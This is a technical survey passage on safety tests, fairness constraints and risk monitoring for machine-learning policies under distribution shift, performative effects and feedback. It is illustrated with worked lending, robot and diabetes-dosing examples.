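Suppose the lender refuses 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, and the second model overestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 15 points in group 1 and 5 points in group 0. The distortion is $0.6\cdot 0.15 - 0.3\cdot 0.05 = 0.075$. The groups would look equally qualified if group 1's true repayment rate were 7.5 points lower than group 0's.

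The true difference stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the measured difference and the distortion are each within $\varepsilon/2$. Valdrighi and colleagues bound the errors $\epsilon_s$ by reweighting past approvals to resemble the refused applicants. This requires the support condition to hold for the combined approvals of all policies so far. They also assume that how decisions affect people doesn't change over time, and suggest periodic retraining if it does.

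Their theorem holds "with high probability", but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so a lender can't turn it into a safety test with a chosen $\delta$. As printed, the bound also limits the prediction error only from above. If the second model underestimated repayment by 30 points, an upper bound of zero would be valid and the condition would appear to hold, so the lender would also need a lower bound.

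The resulting algorithm, SELLF, adds penalties for these quantities to a standard reinforcement learning method. In a lending simulation based on US credit scores, it had an average equal-opportunity gap of 0.03, within the tolerance of 0.05. Algorithms that measured fairness only among approved applicants had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about the same as one with no fairness goal. One of them had a gap of 0.05 when given every true label. SELLF's fairness reduced the lender's reward, which includes a starting capital of 1,000, from about 1,625 to 1,246.

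In a school-admissions simulation, the gap in students' chances of passing an exam was 0.12 under SELLF, and no algorithm met the tolerance. All these policies learned over 500,000 simulated steps, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning through deployment may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences. Controlling risk across repeated retraining requires other methods.

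#### Fairer policies that pay for themselves

The same three researchers also asked when a fairer policy is also better for the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a version of Liu and colleagues' model in which each applicant returns once, with a score changed by a fixed amount after a repayment, default or refusal.

A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default breaks even on an applicant with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If repaying raises that applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, the next loan is worth $0.9 - 0.1\cdot 5 = 0.4$ to the lender. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approving the applicant today therefore has an expected future value of $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 0.4 \approx 0.33$. A lender that looks only at today's data misses this value, and a small weight on fairness pushes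 it to approve such applicants.

A test on US credit scores defined fairness as a low refusal rate in the worst-off group. The lender gave fairness a weight from 0 to 1. When a repayment raised scores by 75 points and a default lowered them by 150, any weight below about 0.19 was too low, because some fairer policy did at least as well on both profit and fairness after deployment. When a repayment raised scores by 150 points, the threshold was 0.27. But when fairness meant equal refusal rates, the lender did best by giving it no weight. Equalising the rates also meant refusing more White applicants, who were 88% of the population.

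This analysis covers one step of assumed dynamics, with no confidence level and no test on held-out data. It also contains a warning against treating the lender's results as a sign that borrowers are doing well. In one simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. Approving more Black applicants then improved both the lender's accuracy and its refusal rate in the next round, because defaults had made people who might have repaid less likely to do so, and the lender could now correctly refuse them.

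## When the deployed model changes the data it will meet

A lender's decisions today affect the credit scores it sees next year. The bank's rural expansion was simpler, because 70% of its new applicants would be rural whichever model it chose. If applicants respond to the model, each candidate $\theta$ has its own deployment distribution $Q_\theta$, and the bank needs

$$\Pr\big(g_{Q_\theta}(\theta) \le 0 \ \text{ for } \theta = a(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

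The safety data, however recent, come from people who were responding to the old model.

### Applicants who respond to a cutoff

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this problem in a general form. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. One special case is strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision.

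Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and someone with a score of $x$ repays $x$% of the time. The bank wants at most 20% of approved applicants to default. In its old records, the lowest cutoff that achieves this is 60. But applicants learn the cutoff and find they can gain up to 10 points by closing unused credit cards, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay. Everyone with an original score of 50 or more now gets a loan, and 25% of them default.

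People who showed a score of 60 used to repay 60% of the time, but most people who show that score now had original scores in the 50s. The relation between features and outcomes has therefore changed, and reweighting by features can't correct for that.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. In the new records, people who show 61 or more really have those scores, so a cutoff of 61 looks safe. Applicants then adjust to 61, and 24.5% of borrowers default. The bank keeps raising the cutoff, but each one up to 69 passes a test on the latest data and then breaks the limit once applicants adjust. A cutoff of 70 works, because it lets in people with original scores of 60 or more. But now nobody shows a score between 60 and 69, so in the latest records a cutoff of 60 would approve the same people. A bank that prefers the lowest passing cutoff goes back to 60 and repeats the cycle.

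### A stable model can be unsafe

Perdomo and colleagues study when repeated retraining converges. They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the distribution it induces, so that retraining would return the same model. Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on how far the data move, on average, per unit of change in the model's parameters. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat directions) and $\eta$ is small enough, retraining converges quickly to a single stable model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

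A stable model can still violate a safety constraint, because stability is defined only in terms of the loss. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the default rate. A forecast of 10% leads to 15% defaults. The bank retrains and forecasts 15%, which leads to 17.5%, and so on until it forecasts 20% and 20% of borrowers default. The model is then stable and its forecast is correct, but the default rate is above a safety limit of 15%.

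The stable model isn't the most accurate choice. Its mean squared error is 0.16, but if the bank forecast no defaults and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when people respond weakly to the forecasts, but in this example their bound allows a distance of 1, the whole range of possible forecasts. Searching directly for the most accurate model is also hard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that such a search may stop at a model whose expected loss isn't low. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) cites research on the social harms of repeated retraining, including Liu and colleagues' work on delayed impact.

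A bank that knew $\eta$ could build a safety test from it. If a harm $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_\theta}[H] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q_{\text{old}}}[H] + L\,\eta\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert .$$

In the interest-rate example, $L\eta$ is one half. If the old forecast was 5%, the default rate was 12.5%. A candidate that forecasts 9% can raise that rate to at most 14.5%, so the bank would add 2 points to its usual confidence bound.

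However, data collected under a single model provide no information about $\eta$. The inequality also gives no finite bound for approval rates, because an arbitrarily small change in someone's score can move them over the cutoff. Finally, Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model induces the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it, which rules out drift from causes other than the model.

### When past actions cause the drift

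Unlike Prognosticator and SPIN, the method in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* allows for the possibility that past actions influence how the environment changes. The paper's motivating example is a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both walking and running.

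Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 per day by running and 8 by walking, and each day of running wears it down, lowering both rewards by 1%. After 23 days of running, it earns less than 8 per day by running, while a robot that had always walked would still earn 8. A forecast that treats the wear as independent of the robot's choices would keep favouring running, because running earns more than walking on any given day.

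The method, OPEN, assumes that performance may change but that the rule governing the change stays fixed. If $M_i$ is the environment in episode $i$, $\pi$ the policy under evaluation and $\pi'$ the policy in use, the assumption is

$$\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid M_i;\, \pi'\big) = \Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid J_i(\pi);\, \pi'\big) .$$

The current performance of $\pi$ must therefore reflect everything about the environment that matters for its next performance. This assumption fails if two robots both earn 7 today, one because its motor is worn and the other because its battery is low but will recharge overnight. Conditioning on several past episodes, as the experiments do, makes it more plausible.

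OPEN then works in three steps:

1. Estimate what $\pi$ would have earned in each past episode, using importance weights as before.
2. Multiply the estimate for episode $i+1$ by $\rho_i$, the weight on the whole record of episode $i$. This corrects for the fact that the old policy, not $\pi$, caused the change between the two episodes.
3. Learn to predict this product from the estimate for episode $i$, and apply the prediction repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

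If the robot used to choose by tossing a coin and $\pi$ always walks, the only pairs that count are those in which the robot walked on both days, and each has a weight of 4.

In the third step, noise in the input would bias an ordinary regression's slope towards zero, however much data there was. Suppose the true slope is 0.99, a loss of 1% a day. If the noise's sum of squares is a tenth of that of the true performances, the estimated slope is 0.90, and the robot appears to lose 10% a day. OPEN avoids this bias with an instrumental variable, a quantity correlated with the true input but not with its noise. A first regression predicts each estimate from the one before, and a second uses that prediction as its input. If both regressions are truly linear, the fitted coefficients converge to the right values.

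The experiments covered the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard use, insulin dosing, and dispatching air ambulances in a conflict zone, with 30 trials at each speed of change. OPEN's forecasts were generally more accurate than Prognosticator's, even for insulin dosing, where the drift didn't depend on past actions. The paper attributes the insulin result to Prognosticator's sensitivity to its settings. In one run with the robot, the old policy mostly walked, and OPEN correctly forecast that the performance of a policy that ran more would decline faster after deployment than its reconstructed past performance suggested. When change was fast, the forecasts were sometimes very noisy.

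A safety test would need a confidence bound around the forecast. SPIN's bootstrap can't directly provide one, because its proof assumes independent episodes, and here each episode depends on what the policy did in the previous one.

### A dial between a safe policy and a new one

A policy that keeps learning changes its data even if nobody responds to it and nothing wears out. Suppose that every month the bank updates its policy for contacting late payers. If the first few calls happen to go well, the bank phones more people the next month, so later records depend on chance outcomes in earlier ones. This is called feedback covariate shift. The records are no longer independent, and the next candidate policy depends on the records that will test it, as with SPIN's reused test data.

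Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, starts from a safe policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ whose risk is already within the limit $\tau$. Instead of accepting or rejecting a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$, it turns a dial between the two. At setting $\lambda$, the policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \lambda\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big) .$$

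Suppose the safe policy calls 20% of customers and messages the rest, while the new policy calls 90%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.125 gives the safe policy, 0.5 gives a policy that calls 50% of customers, 2 gives one that calls 80%, and 4.5 gives the new policy.

To estimate the risk at each setting, the method forgets the order of the records. It takes the whole collection, including the record still to come, and calculates how probable it is that each one came last. With $\pi_k$ for the policy in round $k$, the candidate $\pi_\lambda$ as $\pi_{t+1}$, and $\sigma$ for a possible order, the weight is

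$$p_i(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(t+1)=i}\ \prod_{k=1}^{t+1}\pi_k\big(a_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(k)}\big)}{\sum_{\sigma}\ \prod_{k=1}^{t+1}\pi_k\big(a_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(k)}\big)} .$$

Suppose the bank phoned with probability 0.5 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2, and the candidate would phone with probability 0.8. The collection contains two calls and one message. The product of the probabilities is 0.24 if the message came first, 0.16 if it came second and 0.06 if it came last. The message therefore gets a weight of $0.06/0.46 = 0.13$, and each call gets 0.43. Ordinary importance weights would differ between the two calls if they came from different rounds.

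The next loss is unknown, so the method assumes the worst. For losses between 0 and 1, a setting passes if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i(\lambda)\,L_i + p_{t+1}(\lambda) \le \tau .$$

The search starts at the safe end and stops at the first setting that fails. The bank then uses the last setting that passed. The search starts at the safe end because risk may not rise steadily with $\lambda$, and a search from the other end might stop at a setting that passed by luck.

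Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\tau + \max(\tau,\,1-\tau)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen setting when one record replaces another. With $\tau = 0.10$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the expected loss can be as high as 0.118. The theorem holds at any sample size, but only for exact weights. Twenty records already have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, so in practice the method treats all past policies as a single mixture, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting error.

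In tests on three regression data sets, the learner chose which records to label next, with a limit of 20% on infeasible choices. The method kept to that limit while prediction error fell, sometimes below the error without control. In a second test, a small language model proposed sequences that imitated biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Control also slightly improved the best sequence found, but only at limits few people would call safe, which allowed more than 60% of proposals to be infeasible.

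### A bound that covers every setting at once

The guarantee on expected loss allows a bad policy in some runs. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the kind of guarantee a safety test provides, that the policy chosen in each round exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. They changed both the weights and the rule for choosing a setting.

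To approximate the weights, they fill a square table in which row $k$, column $i$ holds the probability that policy $k$ would take the action in record $i$. They then rescale the rows and columns alternately until each sums to one (the Sinkhorn algorithm), and the last row gives the approximate weights. In the example with two calls and a message, the message gets a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.13. That is a large error, but the approximation was better with more data. With 70 breast-cancer records, the estimated rate of missed cancers was 2.63% using Sinkhorn weights and 2.44% using exact ones. Both calculations hold the sequence of policies fixed, although a different order of records would have produced different policies. In a smaller check that allowed for this, the weights still differed very little.

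For the choice of setting, let $\hat\ell(\lambda)$ be the estimated risk and $\ell(\lambda)$ the true one. Guo and colleagues look for a margin that covers the largest underestimate anywhere on the dial:

$$T = \max_\lambda \big\{\ell(\lambda) - \hat\ell(\lambda)\big\} .$$

If $q$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of $T$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting with $\hat\ell(\lambda) + q \le \tau$ is safe, and the user can pick any of them. If none qualifies, the user falls back on a policy already known to be safe.

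A bootstrap estimates $q$. Each round of it draws one random number $\zeta_i$ per record from a standard normal distribution and computes

$$T^* = \max_\lambda \sum_i \zeta_i\, p_i(\lambda)\,\big(L_i - \hat\ell(\lambda)\big) .$$

After many draws, the user takes the $1-\delta$ quantile of $T^*$. All settings share the same random numbers, so the margin reflects that errors at neighbouring settings tend to be correlated. Dividing $\delta$ among 40 settings would ignore this correlation and require a wider margin.

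The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of exceeding the limit in a given round falls to $\delta$ or below, but no theorem covers a specific early round, such as round 5 or round 50. The method is therefore quasi-Seldonian at best. The proof also requires every action to keep some minimum probability and the policies to settle towards a fixed reference policy. This second condition is awkward because the feedback was a problem when the policy kept changing, and the guarantee applies only as the policy stops changing much.

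### Cancer diagnosis, stocks, safety questions and medical claims

| Task | Limit | $\delta$ | Data | Does the policy learn from its own data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer diagnosis | 4% of cancers missed | 0.1 | 50 records, then 20 a round; 500 runs | Yes |
| Choosing one of six stocks | Worst stock chosen 10% of the time | 0.1 | 300 records, then 50 a round; 500 runs | Yes |
| Multiple-choice safety questions | 10% of answers wrong | 0.2 | 512 records, then 128 a round; 200 runs | No |
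| Filtering medical claims | Several limits on the share of false claims | 0.2 | 3,363 responses; 1,000 random splits | No |

The first two tasks are contextual bandits, in which the policy takes one action per case and gets feedback only on that action. In the cancer task, the adjustable parameter made the classifier more likely to call a tumour malignant. In the stock task, it penalised stocks with a high predicted risk.

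In the question-answering task, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters could decline to answer, and a threshold set how confident a second model had to be before an answer was given. Guo and colleagues replayed 11 saved versions of the model from a single training run, so its policy changed from round to round but not in response to the test data. The medical task had no shift, and its threshold set the confidence below which the method deleted a claim from a chatbot's response.

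Guo and colleagues report that the limit held at least as often as $1-\delta$ requires in all four tasks. On the first three, their method had the lowest risk of the methods compared. Its reward was about the same as the alternatives' on stocks, but lower for cancer diagnosis and the safety questions. Only the two bandit tasks test the feedback problem. In the question-answering task, a policy that declined every question counted as a success, much like "no solution found".

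Learn-then-Test ignores changes in policy, but its wide margins kept it within the limit when it started with 512 or 1,024 records from the initial model. With 4,096, it broke the limit in later rounds. Records from the initial model, which was no longer in use, then made up a larger share of the data. The bootstrap method stayed within the limit in all three cases.

Wide margins also leave some of the permitted risk unused. When Guo and colleagues raised $\delta$ to 0.4, methods needed to meet the limit only 60% of the time, but Learn-then-Test and a Hoeffding-style alternative still met it almost every time. The bootstrap's results followed the chosen $\delta$ more closely.

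### When the people change as well

Both methods assume that the distribution of people or contexts a policy meets does not change. The probability of meeting each context is then the same in every order of the records, so it cancels from the permutation weights.

Suppose phone calls lead to complaints from 10% of urban customers and 30% of rural ones, messages lead to none, and the bank wants complaints from at most 15% of customers. A new policy raises the share of customers it phones from 50% to 80%. If 20% of customers are rural, the complaint rate would be 11.2%, and the policy passes given enough data. If 70% are rural by the time the bank deploys the policy, the rate would be 19.2%, which is over the limit. The weights correct for the extra calls but not for the change in customers.

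Guo and colleagues say that their estimator can also handle a change in the people, provided that the user can quantify it. But their theorem assumes fixed contexts, and none of their experiments changes them. A joint method could start by adding group weights to the Sinkhorn table. Under within-group invariance, with $T_i$ for the group of the person in record $i$ and $\Pr_k$ for the shares in round $k$, each entry would become

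$$\pi_k(a_i \mid x_i)\,\frac{\Pr_k(T=T_i)}{\Pr_1(T=T_i)} .$$

The bank can measure the shares in past rounds. For the next round, it could supply an interval for the shares, as in Shifty, and accept only settings that pass at every share in the interval. The bank would not need to divide $\delta$ further, because the bootstrap margin at the true share already covers every setting of the dial.

It would need more data, though. The rural expansion alone reduces the effective sample size to 39% of the records, and phoning 80% of customers instead of 50% alone reduces it to 74%. If the old policy phoned urban and rural customers equally often, the two changes together reduce it to 29%. The proof would also need new work, because it assumes that the population stays the same as the history grows.

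The hardest case is when the policy itself causes the demographic change, for instance if frequent calls drive rural customers to another bank. Next month's group shares then depend on $\lambda$, so the bank needs a separate interval for them at each setting of $\lambda$. It can learn these intervals only from how the shares moved after earlier policies. A year of monthly updates provides at most a dozen such observations, however many customers the bank has.

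## Checking the assumptions before and after deployment

The bank has several years of old records, and it will collect new ones once the rural branches open. Either can reveal that an assumption is false, but each leaves something open:

| Assumption | What data can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether new applicants resemble any old ones in their recorded features | Types of applicant who haven't appeared yet |
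| Within-group invariance | Whether groups stayed the same between past years or regions | Whether they will stay the same next year |
| Covariate shift | Whether outcomes given features changed, once new outcomes arrive | Everything about outcomes until then |
| A trend in performance | Whether the trend would have predicted recent episodes | Whether it will continue |
| Approval unrelated to unrecorded causes of repayment | Nothing, unless the bank approves some applicants at random | The whole assumption, in ordinary records |

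*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calls the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. In medical diagnosis, an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither assumption holds.

### Comparing past years

Shifty's proof requires less than full within-group invariance. For a limit on an overall error rate, the proof only requires the candidate model's error rate to stay the same within each group. The bank can compare those rates between past years.

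The retrained model makes errors on 10% of group A and 22% of group B. With B at 60% of the new population, the overall error rate is 17.2%, and it exceeds the 20% limit if B's rate rises by more than 4.7 points. A rise in B's rate from 22% to 28% between two years would therefore exceed the limit. If the bank had 300 records from group B for each year, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that rise only about half the time.

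Even if the observed rate were 22% in both years, the 95% upper bound on the rise would be 5.6 points, which is still too much. The bank would need about 430 records from group B per year to bring that bound below 4.7 points. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of invariance. The bound on the change is more useful because the bank can add it to the safety test as an allowance and allocate part of $\delta$ to it.

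Comparing regions is usually a harsher check, as when the Californian model's parity gap grew in other states.

Even with unlimited records, this cannot test the future, because the same past can lead to different futures. If a harmful change has the same independent chance of occurring each year, and four yearly comparisons find none, that chance could still be as high as 53% a year at 95% confidence. Ten such comparisons lower the limit to 26%. The chance may also change over time, since a new law or competitor may have no counterpart in the records.

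### Back-testing a trend and examining the weights

To test a trend, the user can hold out the most recent episodes, fit the trend to the rest and compare its forecasts with what happened in the held-out episodes. The number held out should equal $m$, the number of episodes that the real forecast must cover.

App-first is one of the bank's policies for contacting late payers. A straight line through its first three months (38%, 41% and 49%) forecasts 54% for month 4 and 59% for month 5, but the estimates for those months were 48% and 51%. Phone-first's forecasts were also too high, by 3 and 5 points. It's hard to conclude much from these misses. With the monthly noise implied by the five-month fit, app-first's forecast for month 5 would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so an 8-point miss isn't unusual. A back-test on so few months can detect only a trend that fits very poorly. It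 would detect the jump from 30% to 60% after the bank improved its app, because a line through the first three months misses by 30 points.

The weights need a separate check. They should average one over the old data. The delivery riders were 1 in 10,000 old applicants and about 5% of new ones. If 10,000 safety records contain no riders, the average weight is 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the riders' share of new applicants, whom the test has no data on. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* adds this shortfall to its safety margin. But an average of one doesn't prove the weights are right, because a user who wrongly gave everyone a weight of 1 would get the same average. The user should also check the effective sample size and how far the bound moves when a few of the heaviest records are left out.

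### Monitoring that allows repeated looks

After deployment, the bank can monitor the error rate. Repeating an ordinary test every week makes a false alarm more likely, because each repetition is another chance for one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a normal-approximation bound and a 10% error level. The bound was wrong in no more than 10% of runs when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it was wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

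Their monitor uses a lower bound $L_t$ that holds at every time at once. If $\bar R_t$ is the average risk over the first $t$ cases, then

$$\Pr\big(\bar R_t \ge L_t \ \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds the limit. If $\bar R_t$ never exceeds the limit, an alarm requires the bound to fail, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The population may drift in any way, as long as losses are bounded and cases are independent. In the main version of the method, the limit is the risk before deployment plus a tolerance. The user then also needs an upper bound on the earlier risk and has to divide $\delta$ between the two bounds.

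The monitor does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Of the alterations they tried, only shifting the digit sideways consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although it is arguably the alteration that looks mildest to a person.

Unlike a safety test, this monitor leaves the model in use until the data show that it violates the limit. The absence of an alarm may only mean that there are too few cases to detect a violation. A more cautious user could withdraw the model whenever an *upper* bound on the risk exceeds the limit, but, as *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out, a wide upper bound can trigger withdrawal even when the risk is within the limit.

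The running average also reacts slowly. Suppose the error rate was 0.16 for the first 5,000 cases and then rose to 0.22. Even with no sampling error, the average won't pass 0.20 until more than 10,000 further cases have arrived.

### How many labelled cases an alarm needs

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running average. Their method reverses the bets in Almeida and colleagues' safety test, so the user now bets that the model is violating its limit. Starting from a capital of 1, the user computes

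$$K_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\nu_i\,(H_i-\tau)\big)$$

and raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\delta$. As in that test, the stake $\nu_i$ may depend only on earlier cases, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$.

In the running example, group B grows to 60% of the population and the error rate is 0.22 against a limit of 0.20. The best constant stake is 0.125. Each error then multiplies the capital by 1.1 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.975, so its logarithm grows on average by

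$$0.22\ln 1.1 + 0.78\ln 0.975 = 0.00122$$

per case. With $\delta = 0.05$ the capital must reach 20, which takes about $\ln 20/0.00122 \approx 2{,}450$ labelled cases. Larger violations are far easier to detect:

| True error rate | Labelled cases needed, with the best stake |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 9,700 |
| 0.22 | 2,450 |
| 0.25 | 410 |
| 0.30 | 110 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when the harmful change is smaller. If the bank learns 100 outcomes a month and the error rate is 0.22, the alarm takes about two years, and by then the model has made about 49 more errors than the limit allows.

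These counts are optimistic because the user doesn't know the true rate and has to learn a good stake from the data. They also apply only if the betting starts when the violation does. If the user had bet 0.125 on every case while the rate was still 0.16, the capital would have halved about every 115 cases. The stake should therefore stay near zero while the model looks safe.

Another remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any one of the tests signals. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ cases before a false alarm, which is only 20 cases for $\delta = 0.05$. Setting $\delta = 0.0001$ raises this bound to 10,000 cases, but detecting a rate of 0.22 then takes about 7,500 cases.

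The bank can get a much earlier warning if it trusts within-group invariance. The limit is then exceeded once group B makes up more than 50% of applicants, and the bank sees each applicant's group immediately. If B's true share is 60%, the same kind of bet on the share detects that it is above 50% after about 150 applications, without using any outcomes. The bank should still monitor outcomes, because errors can rise within a group without changing its share of applicants.

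*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, from February 2026, addresses the related problem of recalibrating a model's setting as labelled data accumulate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its method keeps the true risk within the limit after *every* recalibration. This requires a wider margin between the observed risk and the limit. With a limit of 0.20, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 records, the observed risk must be at most about 0.151, and with 10,000 records at most about 0.184. The paper proves that no margin of this form can shrink at a faster rate and keep the guarantee. However, the method assumes that all the records come from one population, or that the user knows the exact importance weights, and it won't detect drift.

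### Outcomes that arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive in delayed batches. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the delay adds to the detection time. If loans run for two years, the bank makes two years of decisions before it has complete outcomes for any of them.

Using outcomes as they come in would be a mistake, because a borrower can default on a two-year loan in the third month, but one who pays on schedule doesn't finish repaying until the end. After one year, every known outcome is a default. The bank has to wait until all the loans made in a given month have come due, or define an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment in the first six months, which changes the constraint.

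When true labels arrive promptly but are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the few true labels to correct the error estimate based on these predictions. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled cases is 15% when measured against the predicted labels. On the labelled cases, it is 14% against the predicted labels and 20% against the true ones. The corrected estimate is $15 + (20-14) = 21$%. This estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, but good predictions make it less noisy.

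The gain was modest in their experiments, which supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. On images with growing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, and a method without labels never raised an alarm. The correction also needs true labels from the current population, so the bank would still have to wait two years for them.

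### What to do on an alarm

A change in the overall level of outcomes calls for recalibration, while a weaker relation between scores and outcomes calls for a review of the model. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these two changes in models that predict which homeowners will pay off a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, and the model's predictions are too low overall. Xu removes this effect by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and asking only *which* loans they were.

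Xu used US mortgage records from 1999 to 2025 to monitor a model frozen in 2015. The level alarm came in January 2018, and in April another monitor signalled that the relation had weakened. The April alarm is unlikely to be false, because only about 2% of simulated runs with an unchanged relation produced such an alarm over the same period. But a further test, which checked whether the relation had fallen below an acceptable minimum, did not raise an alarm.

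If a trusted policy exists, the natural first step is to return to it. The user should check that it is still safe, because the change that harmed the new policy may have harmed the old one too. An intermediate step is to tighten a threshold. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds in parallel and drop each one that raises an alarm. The remaining thresholds haven't passed a safety test, though, and the false-alarm guarantee applies to each separately. Prinster and colleagues' dial is another way to move partway back to the trusted policy. They point out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one that someone else trained.

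A replacement policy needs a new safety test on data that was collected after the change and wasn't used to choose the policy. Each retest also uses up part of $\delta$. Giving retest $j$ a failure probability of $\delta/(j(j+1))$ keeps the total within $\delta$ however many retests there are. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first three get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. If no policy passes and there is no safe one to return to, the system has to stop making decisions.

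### Policies trained on one patient

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well safety constraints transfer between different simulated diabetes patients, whereas SPIN's simulated patient changed over time. They tested eight reinforcement learning algorithms that limit a safety cost during training. The patients were children, adolescents or adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, they trained each algorithm on a single patient and tested its policies on patients not used in its training.

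The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the eight algorithms, it averaged 83–89% on the training patients and 74–78% on the new patients, a drop of 8 to 13 points. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a clinical risk index below 5. On average, all seven met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had a time in range below 40% on both groups.

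None of these algorithms runs a high-confidence safety test, so the results don't show such a test failing. Training on one patient is also an extreme case, because data from one person don't show how much people differ. Still, a test on that same patient would have passed policies that were unsafe for others.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which checks each proposed action during use. It predicts the patient's glucose for up to two hours after each likely action, using a model that adapts to that patient's recent history, and makes actions with dangerous predictions less likely. Below 60 mg/dL it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. The effect on new patients varied:

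| Diabetes type | Change in time in range, eight algorithms |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.2 to +8.1 points |
| Type 2 with pump | +2.0 to +14.2 points |
| Type 2 without pump | +0.7 to +11.8 points |

The 13–14% gains reported in the abstract are for two algorithms in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Without a pump, three algorithms increased time in range but also made glucose more variable. The shield also did little for PCPO, because the shield can only adjust the actions the underlying policy proposes.

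Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield permits avoids low glucose with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if predicted glucose exceeds actual glucose by no more than a set margin with the same probability. That condition is an assumption about the new patient, and unannounced meals or acute stress can violate it. The theorem also doesn't fully describe the shield used in the experiments, which only discourages risky actions and switches its predictions off between 60 and 80 mg/dL.

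### When environments are the sample

In *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) obtain a guarantee for environments the policy has not encountered. They assume that each new environment is a random draw from the same distribution as the training environments. Safety tests usually rely on the same assumption about individual records. Here, when each environment is a patient, each patient counts as one observation, even with a thousand more days of data.

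Suppose a user wants 95% confidence that a policy is unsafe in at most a share $p$ of environments. If the policy is safe in all $n$ test environments, the user needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, which means 29 environments for $p = 10$%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. These must be separate from the environments used to choose the policy. With the same confidence, bounding average performance to within 5% of its range takes about 600 environments under Hoeffding's inequality.

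Nine new patients would therefore be too few for a strong claim. Even if the policy were safe for all nine, it could still be unsafe for as many as 28% of patients. If the bank's environments are years, it would need 29 years of safe results to claim that at most one year in ten is unsafe, and it would have to assume that all those years, and the next one, came from the same distribution.
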